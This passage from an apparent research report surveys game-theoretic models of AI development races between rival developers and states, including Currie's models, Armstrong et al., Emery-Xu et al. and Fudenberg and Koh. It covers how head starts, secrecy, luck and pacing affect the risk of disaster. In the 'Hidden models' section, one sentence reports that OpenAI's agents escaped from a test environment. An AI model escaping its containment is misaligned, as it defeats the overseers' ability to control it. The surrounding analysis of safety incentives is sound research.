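The gap is so wide because the benefit and danger of a little more AI use cancel out at the planner's optimum, so a developer that goes slightly past it loses almost nothing. If the leader is 3.6 ahead and chooses the optimum, a follower that overtakes it gives up only 0.06% of the utility it would expect from winning at the optimum, whereas it would give up 3.6% by losing. If catching up adds no growth, nothing offsets the danger from the first unit onward, so a short lead is enough to deter the follower. If catching up does add growth, the utility lost by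 overtaking increases with the square of the head start, so it is tiny for a small lead and deters the follower only when the lead is very large.

The result also holds without log utility, but its size changes. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, the lead needed is about 4.4 if catching up adds no growth and 10.8 if it does. The race is also much less dangerous than under log utility. At a head start of 1.8, survival is 88% if catching up adds no growth and 85% if it does, compared with 96% for the planner. Survival therefore depends even more on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls than on whose effort creates growth.

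For a race to AGI, it seems more natural to assume that growth depends on capability, because an economy benefits from what an AI can do, whatever it took to build it. But risky AI use, as defined here, also includes faster adoption and deregulation, and a follower that adopted AI faster would presumably get some growth from that. The lead that restores the planner's optimum would then fall between the two figures.

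### Faster growth, greater danger and poorer followers

In Currie's model, faster growth from AI makes the race safer, even though a more valuable prize usually makes a contest fiercer. Both developers get richer, including the loser, so it takes less AI use before the follower prefers safety to coming first. If growth per unit of AI use doubles from 10% to 20%, the leader's AI use at a head start of 1.8 falls from 140 to 70, and the chance of survival rises from 25% to 50%. If catching up adds growth, the same change doubles the chance of survival from 9% to 18%.

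The planner, by contrast, takes more risk when growth is faster. Its optimum rises from 40 to 70, the level the race also reaches. Faster growth therefore removes the harm done by competition in this example, although half of all such worlds still end in disaster.

More dangerous technology can have a similar effect. In Currie's formula, survival is 25% when each unit of AI use carries a 1% danger, 44% at 2%, and 79% at 3%. At 3.5%, neither developer uses any AI. Across these four levels of danger, expected utility falls from 4.9 to 4.5, then rises to 5.4 and 6. Developers can therefore be better off with a more dangerous technology, because the danger that threatens a leader also discourages its rival. A planner could never gain this way, because it could always use a safer technology more carefully.

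This works only if the follower knows about the danger. Currie concludes that public awareness of the risks could be especially valuable, and adds that very high danger also leaves more room for one developer to underestimate it badly and race anyway.

So far, the two developers have started out equally rich. A follower that starts out poorer races harder, in line with Jones's point that poor people would gamble more readily on AI than rich people. If the follower has one tenth of the leader's consumption, the deterring level at a head start of 1.8 rises from 140 to 163, and survival falls from 25% to 20%. Even a follower resigned to losing would like the leader to take more risk than the leader would choose, because the follower will be poorer and growth matters more to it.

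The follower's poverty and the length of the leader's head start are distinct but may be connected, since a country that is behind in AI may also be behind in income. Currie therefore also treats the head start as the amount of AI use that would raise the follower to the leader's income. A longer head start makes overtaking more dangerous but also means a poorer and more desperate follower. The first effect is usually stronger, so a longer lead usually makes the race safer. With a penalty of 0.3, a longer lead makes the race more dangerous only if the follower has less than about one twelve-thousandth of the leader's consumption, and at that level, in the model, the follower's life is worse than death. With a penalty of 0.9, the threshold is about one hundredth of the leader's consumption.

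The argument that a poor follower races harder holds only if the follower would remain poorer than the leader would be in the same position, even after winning. If a head start consists of the AI use that closes the income gap, a follower that catches up also closes the gap. If the loser then gets 70% of the winner's consumption, as the rules of the race specify, the follower's initial poverty no longer affects the calculation, and the deterring level returns to 140. Currie acknowledges being unsure about this step in the draft.

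### Reasons to doubt the wealth effect

Currie doubts that wealth would hold back a follower in practice, and writes in the draft that it is hard to imagine China being persuaded not to race by the argument that there will be enough growth for everyone. The wealth effect disappears if the follower does not trust the winner to share. As the penalty approaches 1, the level needed to deter the follower grows without limit, and a follower that expects to lose everything will overtake at any level of danger.

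The idea has a stronger basis where a single decision-maker controls the technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call safety "a luxury" and show that a planner gives up more consumption for it as society gets richer, so the danger may first rise and then fall. They note that this effect vanishes if a catastrophe destroys a fixed proportion of consumption, because rich and poor people would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid it. In the race, then, wealth deters a follower only if a disaster kills people or does something equally final. If a disaster merely left survivors with a tenth of their consumption, the wealth from the leader's AI use would not deter the follower.

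The same problem arises if the loser gives up more than consumption. Jones finds that longer lives justify far more danger than higher consumption does. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, a society would accept a one-off extinction risk of 4.9% for growth of 10% a year, but 29% if AI also halved the death rate. An extra year of life, unlike an extra dollar, doesn't lose its value as people get richer. If the winner could keep life-extending medicine to itself, the loser would give up a share of its utility, not just of its consumption. A follower that stood to lose 30% of its utility would overtake at any level of AI use unless it was at least 36 units behind.

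Data on how people value their own safety only weakly support the wealth effect. The effect exists if the value of a life rises by more than 1% when income rises by 1%, because a year of life then becomes worth more years of consumption as people get richer. The model requires a rise of about 1.17% with logarithmic utility and today's American figures, and about 2.2% with a coefficient of risk aversion of 2. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, which pools earlier estimates, finds 0.5% to 0.7% within the United States and just above 1% in other countries. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* uses 1.5% for low-income countries, 1.2% for middle-income countries and 1% for high-income countries in its sensitivity tests, and the 1.2% figure rests on expert judgement.

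These figures are compatible with a weak wealth effect in poorer countries and none in rich ones. They are hard to reconcile with a coefficient of 2, the case in which the race was relatively safe. If a year of life in the United States stayed worth six years of consumption however rich people became, a planner with Jones's figures would never stop using AI, because the planner stops only when that value reaches ten. A follower less than about six units behind would also never be deterred. However, the estimates come from ordinary differences in income and small risks of death, so they may be a poor guide to a world made vastly richer by AGI.

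Currie expects a different force to matter more in practice: each additional unit of AI use is more dangerous than the last. A follower then has to take even larger risks to overtake a leader who is already taking large ones. The draft suggests representing this by setting the chance of survival to exp(−σa²), and in that version it treats the loser's penalty as a share of utility.

A new calculation with the penalty on consumption, as in the main model, illustrates the difference. If σ is set so that the planner still chooses 40, the planner's chance of survival is 82%. With a penalty of 0.3, a head start of 1.8 and no growth from catching up, the leader's AI use is 64 and survival falls to 60%. In the original model, competition lowered survival from 67% to 25%. The lead that restores the planner's optimum barely changes, at about 3.5, but a smaller lead now does much less harm. The leader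 no longer has to make everyone a million times richer, because increasing danger is now the main limit on its AI use.

### Deterring the follower with safety

In Currie's first model, a leader can make its AI safer only by using less of it, which brings the follower closer to overtaking. The second model makes safety a separate choice, with each developer dividing its output between consumption, computing power and safety. The first to accumulate a certain amount of computing power builds AGI. Currie chooses the figures so that AGI takes around seven years if a developer spends 2% of its output on computing power, and five years if it spends 4%.

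The leader's head start is cheaper computing power. The follower pays 1.6 times as much for it, a ratio Currie bases on the United States' advantage over China. If the leader spends 4% of its output on computing power, the follower must spend slightly more than 6.4% to win. The leader chooses its spending first, and the follower then decides whether to race. A follower that gives up spends nothing on computing power or safety, because only the winner's AI affects the outcome.

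Currie follows Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, in assuming that safety spending can remove only part of the danger, with diminishing returns. Currie adds that safety work takes time, so a developer that spends less on computing power gains safety by arriving later. Currie assumes a 90% chance of disaster without safety spending and lets spending remove up to nine tenths of it, which leaves at least 9%. Jones's baseline risk is only 1%, half of it removable, yet Jones finds that a society with no rival should spend almost 16% of its output on safety.

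The leader can deter the follower in two ways. It can spend more on computing power, which makes racing more expensive for the follower, or it can spend more on safety, which makes losing more acceptable. The follower gives up if

(1 − b) × (survival if the leader wins) ≥ (survival if the follower wins) − (cost of racing),

where the cost of racing is the consumption that the follower sacrifices, measured against the value of the future.

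Setting the cost of racing to zero isolates the effect of safety. With a penalty of 0.3, a follower whose own AGI would have a 60% chance of being safe gives up if the leader's would have at least an 86% chance. But the leader can't get above 91%, so safety alone can't deter a follower whose own chance is better than about 64%. To deter that follower, the leader also has to make racing costly. Safety is therefore a stronger deterrent against a reckless or badly equipped follower than against a careful one.

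This seems to contradict the linear model, in which the leader deters its rival by being more dangerous. The models differ in what the follower must do to win. In the linear model, it must exceed the leader's risk by Δ, so when the leader takes more risk, winning becomes more dangerous for the follower. In the second model, the follower must outspend the leader on computing power but chooses its own safety spending. The leader can therefore make its own AGI safer without making the follower's safer, which makes losing the better option for the follower.

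A leader that spends little on computing power must spend heavily on safety to keep the follower out, and below a certain point no amount of safety is enough. In equilibrium, the leader spends slightly more on computing power than the minimum that can deter the follower, because the safety spending required at that minimum would cut too far into its consumption. It may spend more than the planner would on both computing power and safety. AGI arrives sooner than the planner would want, and the danger is higher despite the additional safety work because that work has less time to take effect. Lower penalties and a larger gap in the price of computing power improve the outcome, as in the first model.

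Currie finds it plausible that China would demand additional safety measures from the United States in exchange for not racing. Such a bargain would depend on conditions that the model assumes. In the model, the leader commits to its safety spending before the follower decides. A real leader would want to cut its safety spending back to the level it prefers for itself once the follower had given up, and a follower that foresaw this would keep racing. The follower would also need to see how much the leader was spending and agree that the spending worked, whereas in the model both sides know everything and hold the same beliefs about the danger.

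The two models also differ in where the resources for safety come from. Currie's developers can take them from consumption and keep their speed, while firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have to give up speed. In the second model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it raises the danger in some markets and lowers it in others. A country with a large economy is closer to Currie's case. A company whose researchers and computing power are already fully occupied would have to slow down to become safer, and its head start would then limit how much safety it could offer its rival.

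## Theory when the lead is uncertain or luck helps decide the winner

In the models so far, both developers know exactly how far apart they are, and the one with the higher score always wins. Real developers have to guess each other's progress, and a lucky breakthrough can put the weaker one in front. Both kinds of uncertainty weaken the link between a head start and safety, and they tend to make close races safer and lopsided races more dangerous.

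### When developers can't see each other's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues draw each developer's capability at random, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. The higher μ is, the less a developer gains by cutting safety. Besides the case in which developers know every capability, they solve one in which each developer knows only its own and one in which no developer knows any, even its own. The formulas are simplest in terms of the safety level, s = 1 − r.

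Suppose that nobody knows any capability and that both developers choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the cut brings a gain of εes/μ. It also makes the developer's own AGI more dangerous by ε, which matters in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/2. The two are equal when

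s = μ/(2e).

If this is more than 1, both developers are completely safe. A developer may not know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues argue that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Now suppose that each developer knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, and that both choose a safety level of kx for some fraction k. A developer's score is then (1 − k)x, and it wins whenever its rival is less capable, which has a probability of x/μ. Cutting safety by ε raises its score by as much as ε/(1 − k) of additional capability would, so its chance of winning rises by ε/((1 − k)μ). The rivals that it newly overtakes are about as capable as it is, so each such win is worth ekx. The cost is ε multiplied by x/μ, the chance that it would have won anyway. Setting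 the gain equal to the cost gives k = 1/(1 + e), and therefore

s = x/(1 + e),

again up to a maximum of 1. The strongest developers are the most careful, and one with no capability at all takes no precautions.

If e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither developer knows either capability, but it averages 78% when each knows only its own and 67% when both capabilities are known. Knowing only its own capability raises the risk because a strong developer uses some of its advantage to be safer, which brings its score closer to a weak developer's. At an enmity of 0.5, scores spread over only a third of the range of capabilities, so a developer that cuts safety slightly overtakes three times as many possible rivals as it would if nobody knew their own capability.

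These averages don't show how risk depends on the size of the head start. A leader that knows only its own capability can't respond to the size of its lead. With the same figures, a leader at the top of the range runs a 67% risk whether the follower is just behind it or has no capability. If both capabilities were known, its risk would be 100% in the first case and zero in the second. The formulas imply that secrecy makes the race safer when the head start is less than e/(1 + e) times the leader's capability (one third of it in this example) and more dangerous when it is larger.

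Secrecy is safer on average when capability matters much more than risk-taking. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 3, the chance of disaster is 8% if each developer knows only its own capability and 16% if both capabilities are known. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under secrecy only weak developers take large risks, and a weak developer wins only if its rival is also weak. When capabilities are known, developers take large risks if their capabilities are close, which happens more often than both being weak. The race is safest when neither developer knows even its own capability, but that is not a realistic policy.

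### How decisive a lead is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the other rules of the 2013 model but let luck influence the winner. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology. The probability that a state wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)),

where m measures how decisive the race is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the 2013 race. The paper suggests that m is low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when the technology is an improved version of something that already exists.

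More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety raises the chance of winning by more. Solving the model for two equally capable states that know they are equal gives a safety level of 2/(em), capped at 1 (complete safety), where e is enmity and m is decisiveness. At an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero if m is 2, 56% if m is 5 and 89% if m is 20. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are hidden, more decisiveness always raises the danger, except where the danger is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that the danger is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that is almost pure chance.

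In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close together. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, the second effect is stronger only if m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, so openness is safer in less decisive races.

Luck improves safety more when capabilities are public, because public races are closer. Without luck, a leader that can see its rival takes just enough risk to stay in front, so the two finish almost level. Even a little luck then greatly reduces the leader's chance of winning, and further cuts in safety do less to improve the odds. Under secrecy, the winner usually has some margin to spare, so a little luck barely changes anyone's choices. Secrecy's advantage in this example is also limited when there is no luck at all, because the 2013 formulas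 then put the chance of disaster at 49% whether capabilities are public or each state knows only its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with twentieth-century races, including the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly instead of giving up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy led the United States to race harder because it believed it was behind, and that proof of a real Soviet lead might have prevented the build-up. But the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up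 came after it knew it was ahead, which fits the theory poorly.

The paper uses Sputnik as its example of a close, public race. The Soviet launch in October 1957 surprised the American government, which had given its own satellite programme a low priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and built six weapons without starting a race with its neighbours. The model predicts how much safety competitors give up, and these cases show less about that than about how fast states built.

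The development of the atomic bomb is a closer test of the effect of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready, and secrecy and spending rose. The country later went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still feared it would ignite the atmosphere. Greater certainty may have contributed to this, but so did America's entry into the war.

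When the winner is certain, a race in which the loser's technology adds to the danger has no stable outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that it does have an equilibrium when the winner is uncertain, and that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share of responsibility grows. If overall safety is the average of the two states' safety levels, the follower's recklessness does harm even when it loses, and each state's precautions partly protect its rival's victory, which it values less than its own. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, each state then chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety mattered.

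### A head start in a race with luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues focus on decisiveness and information, so most of their results average over head starts of every size. The new example below adds luck to the linear model to isolate the effect of a known head start.

Suppose that chance adds something between −w and w to the leader's lead in score, with every value equally likely. If the leader's risk is r₁ and the follower's is r₂, the leader wins with probability

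1/2 + (Δ + r₁ − r₂)/(2w),

as long as this is between 0 and 1. Each developer now weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly more dangerous AGI. Setting the two equal gives the best responses, in terms of safety:

s₁ = [w + Δ + (2 − e)s₂]/2 and s₂ = [w − Δ + (2 − e)s₁]/2.

At an enmity of 0.6, if one developer takes 10 more points of risk, the other takes 7 more. Unlike in the race without luck, both adjust gradually and neither has to give up, because the follower always has some chance of winning.

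Solving the two equations together gives the equilibrium:

r₁ = 1 − w/e − Δ/(4 − e) and r₂ = 1 − w/e + Δ/(4 − e).

If w is 0.3, enmity (e) is 0.6 and the head start is 0.2, the leader runs a 44% risk and the follower a 56% risk. The leader wins 64% of the time, and the total chance of disaster is 48%. With no head start, both would run a 50% risk. The head start therefore mostly moves risk from the leader to the follower. The average of the two risks stays at 1 − w/e however long the lead is, and the total chance of disaster falls only because the safer developer wins more often.

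Short leads therefore barely improve overall safety. The reduction in danger grows with the square of the head start, so it is less than 2 points at 0.2, about 6 at 0.4 and about 15 at 0.6. The leader needs a head start of 0.9 before it can be completely safe, compared with 0.6 in a race without luck. Changes in enmity have a much larger effect. If the two developers were equal, halving enmity from 0.6 to 0.3 would eliminate the danger.

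A forum post, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* (2018), derives a rule that covers this example and many others. Giving up some safety for speed lowers a developer's chance of building a safe AGI and raises its chance of winning. The developer should make this trade if the percentage fall divided by the percentage rise is less than the share of the payoff it expects from winning that it would lose if its rival won. In the example, one more point of risk would lower the leader's chance of a safe AGI by 1.8% and raise its chance of winning by 2.6%, a ratio of 0.68. The leader would also lose 68% of its expected payoff if the follower won, so it has no reason to change its risk level.

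The rule also explains why the 2013 race is so dangerous. When a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, making the cut is almost always worthwhile. A reader of the post argues that such sudden jumps in the odds mostly don't exist, because developers are unsure who will win and a company that comes second can still gain a lot. If so, sharing information about capabilities would do less harm than the 2013 results suggest.

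Under this rule, a developer that values a rival's safe AGI as highly as its own may still take more risk if the rival is reckless, because its own victory would be safer. The post gives an example, and a reader who corrected its arithmetic found that the careful developer should move towards its rival's level of risk if its chance of winning would otherwise be below one in four. Against a much safer rival, a developer should become safer, even if that makes it more likely to lose.

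Luck doesn't always make the race safer. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.6, using the safest equilibrium when there is more than one.

| Range of luck (w) | No head start | Head start of 0.2 | Head start of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 78% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 64% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 48% | 44% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 16% | 13% |

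Equal developers become steadily safer as luck grows. But when one developer has a lead, a little luck is harmful. To be certain of winning, the leader has to stay ahead by at least w after both have chosen their risks, so luck in effect reduces its head start by w. Once luck is large enough, guaranteeing a win takes too much risk, and the leader accepts that it might lose. Beyond that point, more luck makes cutting safety less useful to both developers, and the danger falls.

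The contest studied by Emery-Xu and colleagues behaves the same way, which helps explain why they find that more decisive races are usually, but not always, more dangerous. When capabilities are public, enmity is 0.6 and the head start is 0.4, solving their equations gives a chance of disaster of 18% if m is 5, 41% if it is 10 and 45% if it is 20, but only 33% if luck plays no part. The result that a large enough lead makes the leader safe therefore depends on the leader being certain that its lead will hold.

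### Long shots and danger

In these models, luck is a feature of the technology, but developers can also choose how much to rely on it. One might improve a proven method in small steps, while another tries an approach that will probably fail but could produce a breakthrough. The second approach has a higher variance, meaning its results are spread more widely around their average.

A trailing developer has good reason to prefer high variance, because on average it loses. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader in an endless race picks the safe technology and the laggard picks the risky one, which fits the idea from sport that the laggard has nothing to lose. In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, players choose their variance without changing their average progress. Patient players take risks when far enough behind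 and play safe when far enough ahead.

Developers can also choose which path to follow. Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, gives the example of two laboratories that each pick one of two ceramics to develop a better superconductor. If both pick the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap between them stays the same. A leader that is well ahead has less to gain from a longer lead than to lose from being caught, so it wants to copy the follower, while the follower wants to choose differently. When one path is slightly more promising, the follower therefore picks the worse one more often than the leader does, and on average it falls further behind. If one path is much better, both take it.

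Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, finds that a follower tries a risky move to catch up, however low the return, and drops out only once the leader has a substantial lead. The leader may also try the risky move if its return is intermediate.

"Risk" in this sense differs from the risk level in an AGI race, because a long shot may neither raise a developer's average score nor make its AGI more dangerous. In the example with luck, the follower ends up 0.08 behind the leader after both have chosen their risk levels. If the follower adopted a less predictable research strategy that widened the range of luck from 0.3 to 0.4, its chance of winning would rise from 36% to 40%, even if neither developer's AGI became more dangerous.

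Once both developers adjusted to the wider range, each would take less risk, because cutting safety would do less to improve its chance of winning. The chance of disaster would fall from 48% to 32%. A follower that gambles on research could therefore make the race safer, but it could also make the race more dangerous if the leader was previously close to certain of winning. At a head start of 0.4, widening the range from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 57%.

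The two kinds of risk can occur together, since researchers may understand an unfamiliar approach less well and find it harder to make safe. But evidence that losing competitors prefer long shots doesn't show that they would risk a shared disaster.

### Buying a chance of being first

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also treat the winner as uncertain, so spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first but doesn't guarantee it. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives.

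The three economists' results suggest that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and everyone may be better off (UChicago Harris, 2026). Two of the economists work at UChicago Harris, a policy school.

In the example with luck, at a head start of 0.2, both developers also gain if the leader can commit to complete safety before the follower chooses. The follower responds by cutting its own risk from 56% to 25%. The leader's chance of winning falls from 64% to 42%, but its expected payoff rises from 0.42 to 0.59. The follower's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.60, and the chance of disaster falls from 48% to 15%. As in the race without luck, the commitment must be binding, because once the follower had settled on 25%, the leader would do better to raise its own risk above 20%.

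The abstract of the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describes no result for unequal firms. Its closest finding is that more resources for every firm can lower the danger in some markets, which UChicago Harris says applies especially when there are few firms. That finding doesn't show what happens when only one firm has more resources.

A much simpler contest, also new to this report, gives some idea. Suppose each developer's chance of being first is its share of the total spending on speed, and its chance of building a safe AGI is half the number of units it spends on safety. Enmity is 1. If both developers have 1.25 units, each spends a third of them on speed, and the chance of disaster is 58%. If the leader has 1.5 units and the follower 1, the leader spends 31% of its resources on speed and the follower 36%. The leader is both faster and safer, with a 48% risk of disaster if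 it wins, compared with 68% if the follower wins. But the follower still wins 44% of the time, so the total chance of disaster falls only to 57%.

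## Theory of races that unfold over time

In most of the models so far, each developer chooses its level of risk once, but real developers watch each other for years and can change speed at any time. A follower that foresees losing may give up early, and a leader can slow down, then speed up again if its rival gets close. The value of a head start therefore depends on how quickly each side sees what the other is doing.

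### When a small lead settles a patent race

Economists first studied the effect of a head start in patent races, where the competitors share no danger. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that even a tiny head start can end such a race at once. In the paper's first example, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research, and the patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone but not for two in competition. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately, even if it would have almost as good a chance of winning.

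The follower drops out because it can foresee how the race would go. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival. From then on, the leader would never quit, and the follower would have to quit because it would still expect a loss. The follower therefore has no reason to start spending.

A follower may stay in the race if it has some hope of taking the lead, which economists call leapfrogging. Research in stages can offer that hope because the follower may make a preliminary discovery first, and the former leader may then drop out. Delays in seeing a rival's progress can also give the follower hope. In another of the paper's examples, each firm advances zero, one or two steps per period and sees its rival's move only afterwards. Moving two steps costs more than twice as much as moving one. A follower two or more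 steps behind drops out, and the leader then moves one step per period because it is cheaper. Tied firms both move two steps per period if the finish is close enough.

A follower one step behind has to bet that the leader will move slowly. Suppose the patent is worth 10, a fast move costs 2, a slow move costs 0.5, and the leader needs one more step. If the leader moves slowly and the follower moves fast, they tie and each has a 50% chance of the patent. In equilibrium, the leader moves slowly 40% of the time, so the follower's expected gain from moving fast equals its cost. The follower gives up 70% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent between moving fast and slowly. As the delay in seeing each other's moves shrinks towards zero, the follower loses its chance to catch up and any lead becomes decisive again.

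Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, find that the winner of a race for a single prize often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. The rival matters for longer when there is technological uncertainty. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

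The leader in a patent race slows down to save money once it has discouraged its rival, and an AGI developer in the same position could slow down to be safer. But the follower in a patent race gives up because research costs money and second place earns nothing. A trailing AI company that sells its models during the race has less reason to give up.

### Racing against the speed of safety

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models companies of this kind. Each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed m, between 0 and 1, that neither firm controls. (This m is unrelated to the decisiveness of a race.) The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the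 threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, may grow with the frontier's distance above the threshold. If the firms pause above the threshold, their existing models stay dangerous until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

The race has no finish line. A firm with capability A₁, facing a rival with capability A₂, earns profits at a rate of

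exp(αA₁ − βA₂).

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is to avoid disaster.

Suppose that the firms are tied at the threshold and that the hazard above it is constant. If both race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − m)(α − β), but both face the hazard. They are better off pacing together if the hazard is larger than that extra growth. A firm that slows down alone, against a rival that always races, gives up more growth, (1 − m)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is larger than this amount.

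With α = 2, β = 1 and m = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh show that they divide the possible races into three groups:

| Hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

Here each firm's choice depends only on the two firms' current positions and the threshold. Threats to punish past behaviour can also sustain permanent pacing in the middle range, but not below 0.5, because each firm can guarantee itself the payoff from racing.

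In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. The hazard rises with distance above the threshold, and racing is worth as much as it would be under a constant hazard of 0.9. The leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits if it races from the start, but 0.3396 if it paces until the follower catches up and both then race. Pacing gives the leader a short period of safety, but it gives up its lead. If the follower would instead pace after catching up, waiting would be worth 0.370 by their formulas, so the leader would wait.

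Under these cutoffs, firms may race even when the risk of disaster is high. Suppose a year of full-speed development doubles a firm's profits when its rival stands still, β is half of α, and m is 0.5. Pacing then becomes an equilibrium only when the chance of disaster reaches about 16% a year, and racing remains an equilibrium until that chance reaches about 29%. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. The model fits very fast growth poorly, because it requires firms to discount the future faster than joint racing raises their profits. In this example, the discount rate must exceed 35% a year.

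Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If m rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the original example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if the hazard rises gradually from zero, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities, since racing firms then pull ahead of the threshold only slowly.

### How long a lead the leader will give up

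When pacing is an equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader chooses whether to wait for it, either by pacing at the threshold or by pausing above it. A leader that waits gives up its lead, but once the firms are tied, they can hold back together. With a longer lead, the leader has more to give up and must wait longer before its rival holds back. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a leader that races with a given lead would also race with a longer one.

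The figures below are new calculations that use their formulas with a constant hazard, α = 2, β = 1, m = 0.5 and their discount rate of 3. The leader starts at the safety threshold. A lead of 0.1 is the capability a firm gains in 0.1 units of time at full speed.

| Hazard | Longest lead at which the leader waits | Leader's profits at that lead, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.1 times |
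| 0.7 | 0.10 | 1.3 times |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 2.4 times |
| 1 or more | Any lead | No limit |

In the middle range, a longer head start makes the leader more dangerous, the opposite of the result in the 2013 race. The leader here earns money every day it is ahead, so it loses some of that income if it slows down. In the 2013 race, only the finish matters, so a leader can use part of its lead for safety and still collect the whole prize.

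The leader is also less willing to pause the further it is above the threshold, because it would spend longer in danger, without growing, until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.9, tied firms pause if they are less than 0.062 above the threshold. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of its rival pauses only if it is less than 0.024 above the threshold, and otherwise races on. If the hazard rises gradually, a leader just above the threshold may race a little further before it pauses, since the first steps add little danger.

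### Hidden models

Pacing depends on each firm seeing quickly when the other speeds up. In another version of the model, a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. Each firm paces until it sees its rival speed up, and then races. A firm that cheats can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − m) times the lag. It keeps that lead because the rival can't go faster than full speed.

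With the same numbers as in the table, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.6 only if the lag is shorter than about 0.09 units of time. In that time, a firm moving at full speed while its rival stood still would increase its profits by about a fifth. At a hazard of 0.9 the lag can be as long as 0.61, and at 1 or above it can be any length. Below 0.5, even the shortest lag is too long. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

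The assumption that a model is harmless until its release is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. If hidden models were dangerous from the start, cheating would be less attractive, because the danger would arrive before the profits.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study the opposite problem, in which a firm can't be sure that its rival will notice when it stops. Both firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If firms learn of a rival's stop slowly enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. Faster news makes stopping safer, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. When firms are moderately confident that their rival is rational, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, before still better monitoring restores it. If they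 have little confidence that their rival is rational, they always race to disaster.

### Should the follower stop first?

According to an argument known as pausing from behind, the follower should stop first. Suppose that the first developer to build AGI takes everything, that the follower cannot catch up, and that the follower would rather lose to a safe AGI than suffer a disaster. The follower then loses nothing by stopping, and it gains if there is any chance that the leader will respond by taking more care. The leader can do so without giving up the win if it would see the follower start again and could still finish first. Similarly, in the one-shot race, the leader takes less risk when the follower does.

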